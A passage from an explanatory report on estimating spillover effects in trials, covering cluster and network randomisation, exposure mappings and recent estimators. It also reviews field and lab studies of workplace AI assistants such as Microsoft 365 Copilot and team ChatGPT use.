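All of these results assume that the number of clusters grows while their size stays below a fixed limit. Park and Kang consider this reasonable for twins, households, classrooms and small villages, but not for the 50 American states or for hospital systems. A company that tests an assistant in ten departments of 1,000 people is more like the states and hospital systems. With a correlation of 0.2 between colleagues' scores, the average over those 10,000 people has a standard error of 2.1 points. The same number of people in 5,000 pairs would give 0.16. Expanding each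 department to 100,000 people would leave the standard error at 2.1, because influences shared by a whole department don't average out within it, and there would still be only ten departments.

Confidence intervals also become unreliable. Lan Liu and Michael Hudgens showed in 2014 that when clusters keep growing, popular estimators of spillover are no longer normally distributed, so the usual 1.96 standard errors on either side may not give 95% coverage. Researchers can avoid this problem by assuming that colleagues affect a user only through a simple summary, such as the share who have access. But Park and Kang point out that an estimator that is efficient under one summary may be inefficient, or even inconsistent, if another summary is the right one.

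With many small clusters, a spillover estimate can be precise but badly biased. In the earlier data where keen households attended an evening class and nobody recorded it, the estimated spillover was 11 points instead of 6. With 50 such households, the 95% interval would run from about 3 to 19, which includes the true value. With 10,000 households, it would run from about 10.4 to 11.6, which excludes it.

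## What happens when influence crosses the boundaries of households or teams?

The methods so far allow members of a household or team to affect one another, as long as nobody outside the group affects them. Children from different households who swap tips at school break that condition, even if the lottery is fair.

Suppose a lottery gives the language assistant to both members of some two-person households and to nobody in the rest. Households with the assistant average 62 points, and households would average 50 if nobody anywhere had it, so the effect of a full rollout is 12 points. But the control households pick up tips from users in other households, which raises their average to 53, while households with the assistant gain nothing from outsiders. The trial therefore estimates an effect of 9 points, and enrolling more households would make that estimate more precise without correcting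 the error.

The error is harder to notice when outsiders help both groups. Suppose contact with users outside the home adds 3 points to everyone's score when half of all households have the assistant, and 6 points when all of them do. Both groups gain 3 points during the trial, so the difference between them would still be 12, but a full rollout would raise scores by 18, from 50 to 68 (62 + 6). Researchers can check for this influence by varying the share of households with access from town to town. If control households score higher in towns with more users, influence is crossing between households.

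### Fewer, larger clusters

The usual remedy is to randomise larger groups, such as whole schools, so that most influence stays inside them. *Causal clustering* (Viviano, Lei and colleagues, 2023) derives a limit on the bias that remains. It assumes that only a person's direct contacts affect them, and that their outcome moves by at most φ points when all those contacts gain access to the assistant. If a coin toss decides whether each cluster gets access, about half of a person's contacts outside the cluster have the assistant, whichever group the person is in. A user's score can therefore differ from its full-rollout value by up to φ/2 times the share of their contacts who are outside the cluster, and a non-user's score can differ from its no-rollout value by as much in the other direction. Together, these errors bias the estimated effect of a full rollout by at most φ times the average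 share of contacts outside the cluster.

Larger clusters reduce that share but leave fewer independent units. The table uses invented figures for 10,000 people, with a standard deviation of 15 points and a correlation of 0.2 within clusters. The typical error combines the largest possible bias with the standard error.

| Unit of randomisation | Contacts outside | Standard error | Typical error if φ = 10 | Typical error if φ = 0.5 |
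|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household of 2 | 60% | 0.3 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| Class of 25 | 20% | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| School of 500 | 5% | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.0 |

Classes are the best choice if spillover is strong, and households if it is weak, so researchers have to guess its strength before the trial, much as they guess an effect size when choosing a sample size. Viviano and colleagues point out that effects in online advertising can be as small as 0.005 standard deviations, which would be less than a tenth of a point on the language test. When effects are that small, randomising individuals may be more accurate than randomising clusters, and their paper gives a rule for choosing between the two.

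### Exposure mappings

A social network has no natural clusters, because your friends have friends who aren't yours. Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, replace the cluster with an exposure mapping, a rule that uses everyone's treatment and a person's own traits, usually a list of her contacts, to put her into one of a few categories. A simple mapping has four categories: only she has the assistant, only her friends have it (at least one of them), both she and a friend have it, or neither she nor any friend has it. Y(z, g) also depends on an exposure mapping, with household membership as the trait. Aronow and Samii call a mapping properly specified if a person's outcome is the same under any two assignments that put her in the same category.

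Even with a fair lottery, researchers can't simply compare the average scores in these categories. Suppose each person gets the assistant with probability 0.1, half of the people have 2 friends and half have 10. The chance that at least one friend has access is 1 − 0.9² = 19% for the first half and 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% for the second. Suppose also that people with 10 friends average 60 points, people with 2 average 50, and the assistant has no effect. People with at least one friend who has access would then average 57.7 and everyone else 53.0, and the 4.7-point difference could be mistaken for spillover.

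Weighting each person by the inverse of her probability of being in her category corrects this, and both averages become 55. The researchers can calculate these probabilities because they ran the lottery. If the formula is too complicated, they can simulate the lottery thousands of times and count how often each person lands in each category. Someone with no friends can never have a friend with access, so the estimate has to leave her out. Aronow and Samii used the method in an experiment in which one lottery chose the schools that would host an anti-conflict programme and a second chose the students who would take part.

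### Clusters cut from a network

To estimate the effect of a full rollout, researchers need people whose surroundings look as they would if everyone had the assistant. The strictest standard is full neighbourhood exposure, in which a person and all her friends have access. If a coin toss decides each person's access, someone with ten friends has a 1 in 2,048 chance of this. A trial of 10,000 people with ten friends each would include about five with full exposure, and about five who lack the assistant and whose friends all lack it too.

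*Graph Cluster Randomization* (Ugander, Karrer and colleagues, 2013) divides the network into clusters of closely connected people and assigns each cluster to treatment or control by a coin toss. If a person and her ten friends fall into three clusters, the chance that all of them are treated rises to 1 in 8, and so does the chance that none are. If this held for all 10,000 people, about 1,250 would be treated along with all their friends, and about 1,250 would be untreated along with all their friends. The estimate weights these people by the inverse of their exposure probabilities and leaves out everyone whose friends are split between treatment and control.

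Ugander and colleagues prove that the variance of this estimator grows at least exponentially with the number of friends when each person is randomized independently, but at most linearly when well-chosen clusters are randomized instead. They build the clusters by picking people who are far apart in the network and grouping everyone else around them. The linear result requires that the number of people within r + 1 steps of anyone is never more than a fixed multiple of the number within r steps.

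Researchers can also relax the definition of exposure, for example by requiring only that 80% of a person's friends have the assistant. If individual coin tosses decide who gets the assistant, the chance that someone with ten friends counts as exposed rises from 1 in 2,048 to about 1 in 37. The estimate is biased if the outcome also depends on whether the remaining two friends have the assistant, but Ugander and colleagues note that accepting some bias may be worthwhile when it reduces the variance.

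### Influence that fades with distance

Neighbourhood interference, the assumption that a person's outcome depends only on her own access and that of her direct contacts, fails if a skill can pass from friend to friend. In a network version of Manski's model, where people's outcomes depend on the average outcome of their contacts, one person's access can affect everyone connected to her through a chain of people.

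Leung (2019), in *Causal Inference Under Approximate Neighborhood Interference*, allows distant influence as long as it fades with distance. Suppose the access of everyone within s steps of a person stays fixed and the lottery is redrawn for everyone further away. The expected change in her outcome must approach zero as s grows, even if she is the person most sensitive to distant influence. In the network version of Manski's model, Leung proves that this change is at most a constant times β^s, where β measures how strongly the average outcome of a person's contacts affects her own. At five steps, this bound is 3% of the constant if β is 0.5 and 59% if β is 0.9.

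Under this condition and some restrictions on the shape of the network, the inverse-probability estimates are consistent and approximately normal. The standard errors must account for correlation between nearby people. People also have to be far enough apart in the network for influence to fade. If everyone in a firm is within three steps of everyone else, no colleagues are distant enough to provide nearly independent evidence. Chandrasekhar and Jackson describe an extreme case where telling any one person a piece of information informs almost everyone. A trial in that network amounts to a single observation. If a useful prompt spread through a whole company this way, it would leave no unexposed employees for comparison.

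### When the mapping is wrong

Nobody knows exactly who influences whom, so most exposure mappings are wrong in some way. Sävje (2021) explains in *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* that researchers use a mapping both to define the effect they are interested in and to claim that nothing else about other people's treatment matters. A mapping can still define the effect even if that claim is false.

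Sävje defines a person's outcome in a category as her average outcome over all the lottery draws that put her there. In the earlier team whose leader's access helps colleagues most, under a mapping that only counts users, the spillover from one user is 2 points if the lottery treats colleagues alike and 4.5 points if it picks the leader half the time. Both figures are correct, but each applies only to its own lottery, so a company that plans to hand out licences differently can't rely on either.

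Even if the mapping is wrong, the estimates approach this average in large samples if people's errors are not too closely related. Suppose each person has a contact whom the researchers failed to record. A coin toss decides whether that contact gets access, which would add 6 points to the person's score, so each score is 3 points above or below its expected value. If 1,000 people all have different unrecorded contacts, the errors nearly cancel, and the average is typically off by about 0.1 points. If they all share one contact, such as a company trainer, the average is off by 3 points regardless of sample size. The spillover estimate is also off by 3 points if the trainer helps only people who have a user among their friends.

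Unlike Sävje, *Higher-order Spillover Effects Under Partial Interference* aims to estimate the effect that runs through the true network, so it treats the gap between that effect and Sävje's average under a wrong mapping as bias. The average is enough for learning how a trial turned out, but the gap matters when designing a launch, because the launch will change the pattern of access over which the trial averaged.

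### What an ordinary comparison still measures

Many trials never record who knows whom. *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference* (Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens, 2017) shows that the usual difference in outcomes between treated and untreated people can still estimate the expected average treatment effect in such trials. This is the average effect of changing one person's treatment while the lottery decides everyone else's. In the household trial with a coin toss for each person, it is 8 points, the direct effect at a saturation of one half.

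Influence must be limited, but its form can be unknown. Two people are interference-dependent if some person's treatment affects both of them. Let d be the average number of people with whom a person is interference-dependent, counting themselves. The estimate converges if d grows more slowly than the number of participants n, and its error is then of the order of √(d/n). With 10,000 people and d = 100, that is 0.1, the same as for 100 independent people. Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for this dependence and can be much too narrow, so Sävje and colleagues propose wider ones.

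One influential person can break the condition. If one lecturer's access changes every student's score, every pair of students is dependent and d equals n. The type of lottery also matters. Sävje and colleagues give an example in which everyone's outcome equals the total number of people treated. Treating one more person raises that person's outcome by 1, but if the researchers fix the total in advance, treated and untreated people have the same outcome and the estimate is zero. A lottery within couples has a similar flaw, which is why giving one licence to every household produced a difference of 4 points.

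### Why the full-rollout effect is harder

Basse and Airoldi (2017), in *Limitations of design-based causal inference and A/B testing*, prove that without assumptions about interference, no estimator of the full-rollout effect is reliable, however large the sample.

If a person's outcome can depend on the entire list of who has access, then her outcome under one list cannot be inferred from her outcome under another. The full-rollout effect compares the list in which everyone has the assistant with the list in which nobody does, and a trial that gives it to only some people observes neither. Suppose two worlds are identical whenever at least one person lacks the assistant, but when everyone has it, scores are 0 in the first world and 100 in the second. The trial produces the same data in both, so any estimator gives the same answer in both and is wrong by at least 50 points in one of them.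 Basse and Airoldi's theorem also covers coin-toss lotteries, where everyone may get the assistant by chance. On a 100-point scale, it implies that every estimator has a typical error of at least 35 points for some set of potential outcomes.

An unbiased estimator exists for coin-toss lotteries, but it is useless. With 20 people, the estimate is zero unless all 20 coins land the same way. If all land heads and everyone scores 62, the estimate is 62 × 2²⁰, or about 65 million points. If all land tails and everyone scores 50, it is about minus 52 million. The average over every possible lottery is exactly 12, the difference between the two scores.

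If people influence only their direct contacts, unbiased estimation is possible, but Basse and Airoldi show that the variance may not shrink as the number of people N grows. They study networks in which each pair of people is connected at random with probability p, and an estimator that uses only people who have the same assignment as all their contacts. The variance falls with N if p is below 1/N, but grows without bound if p is at least 1/√N. In a network of 10,000 people, these thresholds correspond to averages of 1 and 100 contacts per person.

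### One network without a lottery

The doubly robust estimator from the earlier sections relies on many independent clusters. With only one network and no lottery, the researcher has to rely on limits on the number of ties instead.

*Treatment effect estimation with observational network data using machine learning* (Emmenegger, Spohn and colleagues, 2025) adapts AIPW to this case. The researcher summarises each person's surroundings in a few features, such as the share of her friends who use the assistant. The outcome model uses her own covariates and these features, and the propensity model can also use features of her friends' covariates. The estimator remains doubly robust if the features capture every route by which people affect one another. The researcher must still have measured whatever makes friends alike. The method again estimates the effect of a person's own treatment, averaged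 over everyone else's, and Emmenegger and colleagues say that it is not meant for evaluating policies that treat many people at once. They use it to estimate how study time affects the first-year grades of students at a Swiss university, taking friendships into account.

The limit on ties applies to a second graph, the dependency graph, which connects two people if they affect one another or if some third person affects both. The largest number of ties any person has in this graph must grow more slowly than N^(1/4), where N is the number of people in the network. For 10,000 people, N^(1/4) is 10. This is a condition on growth, so 10 isn't a strict cut-off, but it shows how demanding the condition is. Someone with ten friends who each have nine other friends can have 100 ties in the dependency graph. Keeping everyone below 10 ties in such a network would limit each person to three friends.

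In *Causal inference for social network data* (2017), Ogburn and colleagues estimate the effects of policies for the whole network, such as treating everyone. Emmenegger and colleagues report that this method allows the number of ties per person to grow almost as fast as N^(1/2), where N is the number of people in the network, but that the estimate converges at the usual rate only if ties per person have a fixed upper limit. Otherwise it converges more slowly.

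Ties also reduce the data available for training during cross-fitting. Emmenegger and colleagues train the models only on people with no dependency tie to anyone in the held-out part, which keeps the models from learning about held-out people through their contacts. Suppose 10,000 people have ten ties each and the researcher splits them at random into five parts. The probability that a person and all ten of her contacts are outside the held-out part is 0.8¹¹, so the models would train on about 860 people instead of 8,000. With 20 parts, they would train on about 5,700.

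Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Doubly Robust Causal Effect Estimation under Networked Interference via Targeted Learning*, build the condition for double robustness into neural network training. They tested the method on two real networks with partly simulated data, where the true effects were known.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Four recent methods each drop a different requirement. *Higher-order Spillover Effects Under Partial Interference* needs no exposure mapping. *Differences-in-Neighbors for Network Interference in Experiments* (Peng, Ye and Zheng, 2025) estimates the full-rollout effect without the enormous weights that come with full neighbourhood exposure. *Treatment effect estimation under convergent network interference* (Park and Wager, 2026) allows people to have very many contacts. *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems* (Overman,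 Shirani and Bayati, 2026) does not require observing the network.

| Method | What it estimates | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Full-rollout effect | Known network; only direct contacts matter; their effects combine smoothly |
| *Higher-order Spillover Effects* | Spillover from people a given number of steps away | Known network inside clusters that don't affect one another; lottery in which every pattern of access is possible |
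| Park and Wager | Direct effect | Only the share of contacts with access matters; the network keeps a stable overall shape as it grows |
| Overman and colleagues | Full-rollout effect on humans | Known probability that each account is human; a specific model of how outcomes feed back over time |

Peng and colleagues count the effect of a person's access on her contacts as well as on herself. When a coin toss decides each person's access, they add each person's outcome to the outcomes of all her contacts, then compare the average total for users with the average total for non-users. In the households, users average 61 and their partners 59, for a total of 120. Non-users average 53 and their partners 55, for a total of 108. The difference of 12 exactly equals the full-rollout effect, whereas comparing only users' and non-users' own outcomes gives 8.

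In larger groups the method is only approximate. If the assistant adds 10 points only when all three members of a team have it, the ordinary comparison gives 2.5 and the new method 7.5. For a team of eight with the same all-or-nothing benefit, the new method gives only 0.6. Peng and colleagues assume that such abrupt effects don't occur. When spillovers are weak and smooth, the bias falls with the square of their strength, so halving the spillover cuts the bias to a quarter. The method's variance is higher than the ordinary comparison's, but it grows polynomially with the number of contacts, while the variance of inverse weighting grows exponentially. The method also allows smaller clusters, because it corrects for some of the influence that crosses between them.

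*Higher-order Spillover Effects Under Partial Interference* studies how far an effect spreads. Suppose a firm raises the chance of access to an AI assistant from 20% to 80% for the colleagues of a person's colleagues, and leaves everyone else's at 20%. The change in that person's average outcome is the second-order spillover. The researchers avoid guessing how influence works by letting each person's outcome depend on the access of everyone in a wide group, such as a whole village. They apply this method to a trial of a maternal and child health programme in Honduras, where the share of households in the programme varied between villages. A wider group makes it safer to assume that no influence comes from outside it, but it also has more possible patterns of access, and the weights for rare patterns make estimates less precise.

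Park and Wager study networks in which people have hundreds of contacts. Theories that assume few ties don't give valid confidence intervals for such networks. Under Park and Wager's assumptions, the ordinary comparison of users and non-users is approximately normally distributed around the average direct effect. Spillover is harder to estimate. If a person has 300 contacts and a coin toss decides whether each one gets access, the share with access is almost always between 44% and 56%, so the trial provides little evidence about spillover at any other share.

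Overman and colleagues consider online platforms where some accounts belong to people and others to AI agents, and nobody knows for certain which are which. A classifier estimates the probability that each account is human. The researchers form groups of accounts with different expected shares of humans and different treatment histories, and track each group's average outcome over time.

Comparing groups with different shares of humans identifies the effect on humans. Suppose a feature directly adds 9.4 points in a group that is 90% human and 6.4 points in a group that is 40% human. The line through these two results gives an effect of 10 points for humans and 4 for AI agents. Changes in the overall treated share reveal how outcomes feed back through the population, and the fitted model then projects what would happen to humans if every account had the feature or none did. The result depends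 on how accurately the classifier identifies humans. If the first group were really only 80% human, it would gain 8.8 points, and a calculation that still assumed 90% would put the human effect at 9.3 instead of 10. The evidence so far comes from a simulated platform on which language models played both the humans and the AI agents.

### Rivals who never meet

A friendship graph leaves out people who affect one another without contact. Two freelancers who bid for the same contract may never have heard of each other. If an assistant helps some freelancers write better bids, they win contracts that the others would have won. A trial would then show a gain that disappears once everyone has the assistant, as in the earlier example of two job applicants.

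Clustering the friendship network would not help, because rivals are mostly strangers and would fall into different clusters. The trial in French job markets avoided this problem by randomising whole labour markets. Viviano and colleagues mention a related case, where a cash-transfer programme changes local prices for people who got no cash. Peng and colleagues mention shoppers who use up stock that others would have bought. In each case, the graph has to link people who share a market. If there is only one market, everyone is linked, so the researcher must either find more markets or switch the treatment on and off for the whole market over time. Switching works only if the effects of one period wear off before the next, which is doubtful for an assistant that teaches people something.

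### A model that learns from everyone

Influence can also spread through the software itself. A recommender system, or an assistant whose developer trains it on user feedback, can learn from people in the treatment group and then apply what it learned when serving the control group.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) shows how strongly such a system can react. A short-video platform wanted people to sleep more, so it showed randomly chosen users more videos between 1 and 5 a.m. of celebrities telling viewers to go to bed. These users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%, and the higher use continued for weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues conclude that the users' responses had revealed an interest in celebrity videos, and that the recommender kept recommending such videos.

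This is good evidence that an experiment can retrain the system it is testing. It is weaker evidence about the control group, because comparing the two groups shows only what the system learned specifically about treated users and would miss an update that changed everyone's recommendations equally.

The same thing could happen with an AI tutor. Suppose half of the users get a new tutoring mode that raises their scores from 50 to 62, and the developer trains the shared model on their sessions. If that training adds 4 points for everyone, including people without the mode, the trial still shows a gain of 12 points, but launching the mode to everyone would raise scores by 16. If the training instead lowers scores by 2 points for people without the mode, the trial shows a gain of 14, but the launch would raise scores by only 12.

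The developer could give each group its own copy of the model and train each copy only on its own group's sessions. This stops the groups from influencing each other through the model, but each copy then learns from half as much data as it would after a full launch. It also leaves only two independent units, even with millions of users. An unlucky training run would affect everyone in its group, and a standard error calculated from individual users would not include that risk. Training several copies for each group would show how much results vary between runs.

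## What have studies of AI assistants found about spillover?

Few researchers have designed trials of AI assistants to detect spillover. Most have randomised who gets the tool without controlling how many of each person's colleagues have it. The evidence these trials provide on spillover therefore depends on who worked beside whom, and the details of each randomisation matter as much as the main result.

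### Microsoft 365 Copilot in 66 firms

Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft and 66 large firms tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into the email, meeting and document software that the firms' staff already used. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, analysed data on 7,137 workers. Each firm chose its participants, and a lottery within the firm gave half of them a licence, usually for about six months. The researchers could see how long people spent in each program, but not what they wrote.

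A Copilot licence cut the time people spent on email by 1.3 hours a week, from an average of 11.7. Licence holders used Copilot in 41% of weeks on average, and 10% never used it. Dillon and colleagues therefore also estimated that regular users, who used it in at least half of the weeks, saved 3.6 hours a week. This estimate assumes that only regular users saved time, so it is too high if occasional users saved any. Time in meetings did not change significantly.

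Dillon and colleagues suggest that email changed first because people can change how they handle their own inbox but need everyone's agreement to shorten a meeting. If they are right, the larger effects would appear only once most of a team has Copilot, and this trial had few such teams. Firms could buy at most 300 licences each, and the median worker had one close colleague with Copilot.

To test whether colleagues' licences mattered, the researchers used records of emails, chats, calls, meetings and shared documents to identify each worker's closest colleagues, seven on average. They split the workers at the median share of licensed colleagues, 11.9%, and estimated the effect of a worker's own licence in each half. Standard errors are in brackets. The last column treats the two halves as independent, which is only roughly true because they include people from the same firms.

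| Effect of a licence on | Above-median share | Below-median share | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email time (hours a week) | −1.43 (0.25) | −1.16 (0.21) | −0.27 (−0.9 to +0.4) |
| Meeting time (hours a week) | +0.03 (0.07) | +0.13 (0.06) | −0.10 (−0.3 to +0.1) |
| Time to complete a shared document (hours) | −54 (17) | −18 (25) | −36 (−96 to +23) |

None of the differences is significant, but this is weak evidence against spillover. The interval for email includes an extra saving of 0.9 hours per licence in the better-equipped half, where on average only 37% of a worker's close colleagues had Copilot, against less than 12% in the other half. If the saving grew linearly with that share, a 0.9-hour difference between the halves would imply a difference of 2.5 to 3.6 hours between having no licensed colleagues and having a fully licensed team, which is two to three times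 the average saving from a licence. Dillon and colleagues acknowledge that their design may be unable to detect team-level effects.

The two halves also differed before anyone had Copilot. People who would later have many licensed colleagues spent 5.8 hours a week in meetings, and the others spent 4.6. The lottery makes it fair to compare licensed and unlicensed workers within each half, but not to compare the halves with each other. Firms could hand out up to 250 of their 300 licences as they liked, and some drew all their participants from a single department.

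Even with a random share, this split would miss any spillover that helps users and non-users equally. In the household example, it would give −4 points, which is the spillover on users (2) minus the spillover on non-users (6). If both spillovers were 4 points, it would give zero. At work, colleagues with Copilot might write clearer emails that save everybody who reads them half an hour a week. On a team with many licences, licensed and unlicensed members would both save that time, so the gap between them would stay the same. To detect this spillover, a study would have to compare unlicensed workers whose colleagues had licences with unlicensed workers whose colleagues had none. Dillon and colleagues do not report that comparison.

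The researchers could use their licence lottery to estimate the spillover on non-users, at least for small numbers of users. Among unlicensed workers with exactly two close colleagues in the study, about a quarter had no licensed colleague among the two, half had one and a quarter had two. These differences arose by chance, not from the workers' jobs or habits, so comparing the three groups would estimate the spillover. The researchers would have to repeat the comparison for each number of participating colleagues and combine the results. They would also need to identify close colleagues from data that predate the licences, since Copilot might change who works with whom.

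The trial offers a little evidence on whether people's use depends on their colleagues. Methods for correcting non-compliance mostly assume it does not. Within a firm, licence holders with more licensed colleagues used Copilot slightly more often. Going from no licensed colleagues to the median share was associated with a rise of 0.65 percentage points in the share of weeks in which they used it, compared with an average of 41%. This is an association, not necessarily an effect of colleagues' access, and the data include hardly any fully licensed teams.

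Some control workers obtained Copilot licences, and anyone in the trial could have used ChatGPT. Copilot was also in its first year on the market and mainly summarised and drafted text. People whose assistants carry out whole tasks could affect their teammates in ways this trial could not have detected, for example if one person's agent produces work that someone else has to check.

### Pairs at Procter & Gamble

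Researchers can give an assistant to both people writing a proposal and grade the result. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, using one-day online workshops at Procter & Gamble, the consumer-goods company, between May and July 2024. Their analysis covered 791 employees, who worked on real product problems from their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in a pair of one commercial and one research specialist, with or without a chatbot built on GPT-4. Experts who did not know the conditions graded the proposals. The table gives average quality in standard deviations above that of people working alone without AI.

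| | Without AI | With AI | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Working in a pair | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

The 0.37 is the gain for a person working alone. The 0.15 is the effect of full rollout on a pair's joint work, and it is not significant (p = 0.24, 95% interval about −0.1 to +0.4). AI seems to have helped pairs less than individuals, perhaps because a partner already supplies some of what the chatbot does, but chance could easily have produced the difference of 0.23 (standard error about 0.16).

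The experiment can't show how much one person's access helps a partner, because either both members of a pair had the chatbot or neither did, and each pair submitted a single proposal. The researchers could have begun to measure this by giving AI to only the commercial specialist in some pairs, then testing the two people separately afterwards. The closest evidence on what happened inside the pairs is how well they judged their own ideas. Everyone had to come up with five ideas and develop one. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half of the time, while people and pairs with AI did so only about 37% of the time. Those with AI still ended up with better proposals because their ideas were better on average.

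Dell'Acqua and colleagues also took care that participants in different conditions could not affect one another. They told nobody about the other conditions and rewarded the best proposals within each condition, so nobody without AI lost a prize to someone who had it. In normal business, proposals compete for the same budget, and part of a user's gain would come at the expense of colleagues without the tool. It is harder to rule out AI use by control participants. About three-quarters of the participants said they had access to ChatGPT at work, and any control participants who used it during the workshop would have made the measured gains too small.

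### One account or one each

In *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams*, Li, Zhou and Mikel-Hong (2024) came closer to varying how much AI a team has. They randomised 122 laboratory teams of three to five people (435 participants) to have no AI, one shared ChatGPT account, or an account for every member. Each team wrote a series of articles about job hunting and a digital strategy for a retail chain. Independent raters scored the quality of the work from one to ten.

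The average score was 5.59 for teams without AI, 5.99 for teams with one account and 5.97 for teams with an account each. The first account added about 0.4 points, and the extra accounts did not raise the average further. Unlike the split in the Copilot trial, this null result is fairly informative, because the 95% interval for the effect of the extra accounts (−0.30 to +0.17 points) rules out a benefit even half as large as that of the first account. The interval may be slightly too narrow, because the data consist of two pieces of work from each team and these are not independent.

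In the language-learning households, the first licence added 16 points to the couple's combined score and the second added 8. Li and colleagues' teams gained even less from a second account. But everyone in those teams had access to AI, whether the team shared one account or each member had their own. The trial therefore measured the effects of giving a team AI and of adding accounts, but did not test what happens when one member has a private licence and the others must ask her for help. It also lasted only one laboratory session, and a team may need weeks to find uses for five accounts.

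Among teams whose members each had an account, those where one or two people did most of the prompting produced better work. Nobody randomised how teams divided the prompting, and well-organised teams may be more likely both to put one person in charge of the chatbot and to write a good strategy.

Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, randomised how people used AI. All 388 participants, employees of a large retailer, had the same tool. Pairs who had to follow a protocol for using it jointly produced fewer documents, of lower quality, than people who used it as they liked. Li and colleagues' teams shared an account without any such loss, and nobody told them how to share it, so the rigid procedure may have done more harm than the sharing. If so, Y(1, 1), the average outcome when both partners have the assistant, depends on how they divide the work,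 and an estimate from pairs who improvise may not hold for pairs whose manager prescribes a routine.

### New connections between colleagues

An assistant can also change whom people work with. Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues tested this at a European technology services firm with 316 employees, some of whom got an assistant customised with the firm's own knowledge. After three months, the employees with the assistant had become more central in the firm's networks, collaborating and exchanging knowledge with more people than the control group did. Technical specialists gained the most as sources of knowledge, while generalists had the largest increase in completed projects.

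The researchers' two abstracts describe the lottery differently. *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks* reports that they assigned the members of 42 teams to use the assistant or to work as usual, while *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks* reports that they assigned the 42 teams themselves. This difference determines what the trial measures. If the lottery assigned individuals within teams, most control employees had teammates with the assistant, and the comparison gives the effect of a person's own access in a partly equipped team. If it assigned whole teams, the comparison is closer to the effect of a full rollout, although control teams could still work with equipped ones. Assigning whole teams would also make the estimate less precise. Teams had 7.5 members on average, so with a correlation of 0.2 between teammates'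 outcomes, the 316 employees would provide about as much information as 137 independent people.

HCL Review's *Organizational Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI*, a secondary summary for managers, reports that employees with the assistant gained an average of 7.8 collaborators, while the control group gained 1.1. The number of collaborators is an awkward outcome to compare between the groups. If someone with the assistant starts working with a control employee, the count goes up by one for both of them, so the measurement includes spillover.

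Suppose the two groups were the same size and the counts include only ties between participants. Control employees gained 1.1 ties each, so unless they also dropped old ties, the average user's 7.8 new ties included at most 1.1 with control employees and at least 6.7 with other users. A lone user would have no other users to connect with, and so might gain far fewer than 7.8. After a full rollout, each person would have twice as many fellow users to connect with but no more hours in the week, so the gain could be larger or smaller than in the trial.

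Another trial, *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration*, may show whether AI leads people to consult their colleagues more or less. The American Economic Association's RCT Registry lists it as in development and scheduled for July 2026 to February 2027. It will randomly assign workers to work alone or in teams, with or without AI, and record how often and when they turn to teammates and supervisors. A supervisor who gets fewer questions has more time for her own work, while a junior who asks fewer questions may learn less from her. Neither effect would show up in a measure of the junior's output that week.

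### Conversations after using a chatbot

In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) use "spillover" in a different sense. They ask whether contact with an AI system changes how people later talk and work with other people. In their first experiment, participants used ChatGPT to answer customer complaints. The researchers randomly set it to write in an empathic or a formal style, then interviewed each participant face to face. In the second, teams of three or four solved a problem with a voice assistant, and the researchers varied how helpful it was and how human it sounded.

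People who have just dealt with the same complaints will use many of the same words whether or not an AI has influenced them, so Riedl and colleagues counted only the reuse of words specific to the AI, beyond the vocabulary that the task itself produces. They report that the assistant affected people's language, what teams paid attention to and how close the members felt to one another. These effects persisted after the AI was gone, and appeared even among people who said they did not trust it.

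These experiments cover only the first half of the route by which interference occurs, from the assistant to the people exposed to it. In the first experiment, the people whose speech changed had used the chatbot themselves. In the household example, this is like finding that the brother uses the assistant's explanations, which he must do to pass them on, without testing his sister. In the second experiment, the whole team heard the assistant, so there were no non-users whose outcomes could change. Both experiments also randomly assigned versions of an assistant, so they identify the effect of its style or quality. The conclusion that mere exposure to AI is enough to change speech relies on the researchers' estimate of what people would have said without it.

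The finding complicates trials that keep users and non-users apart while they work but let them talk afterwards. A control participant who chats with a user over lunch may pick up the assistant's way of framing a problem without either of them noticing. Participants can't report influence they didn't notice in a questionnaire, so researchers would have to prevent it or measure it with an unexposed group.

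### Coauthors and rivals in academic publishing

*GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* tracked 107,418 social and behavioural scientists from 2019 to 2025, without randomly assigning AI use. It identified twelve words that had become at least three times as common since 2021, and classified researchers as AI-assisted writers if those words made up a larger share of their titles and abstracts after ChatGPT appeared than before. It matched each of these writers to a researcher with a similar record who showed no such change. By 2025 the AI-assisted writers published 72% more than the comparison group, relative to the gap in 2022.

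Excluding comparison authors who had ever written with an AI-assisted writer raises the estimate from 72% to the 88% mentioned earlier. If spillover explained the whole rise, it would have increased the comparison group's output by about 9% (1.88 / 1.72 = 1.09). That is plausible because AI-polished drafts are easier for a coauthor to revise, and a paper that a user writes with a non-user adds one publication to each person's record.

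Excluding comparison researchers who have worked with an AI-assisted writer does not bound the spillover. Those who remain tend to have fewer coauthors, so the exclusion changes who is in the comparison group as well as how exposed they are, as the authors acknowledge. It also removes only the spillover between coauthors. A comparison researcher may still learn to use a chatbot's suggestions from a colleague she has never published with.

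Rivalry could push the estimate in the opposite direction, and excluding coauthors does not correct for this. The AI-assisted writers' output in the top 5% of journals rose by 81% relative to the comparison group. If those journals publish a roughly fixed number of papers, some of the additional ones displaced papers by other people, possibly including comparison authors. The measured gap would then include the comparison authors' losses, as in the example of two applicants for one job, and it would shrink if everyone wrote with AI. A researcher could test for this by checking whether comparison authors did worse in fields where more of their competitors had adopted AI, although fields differ in other ways too.

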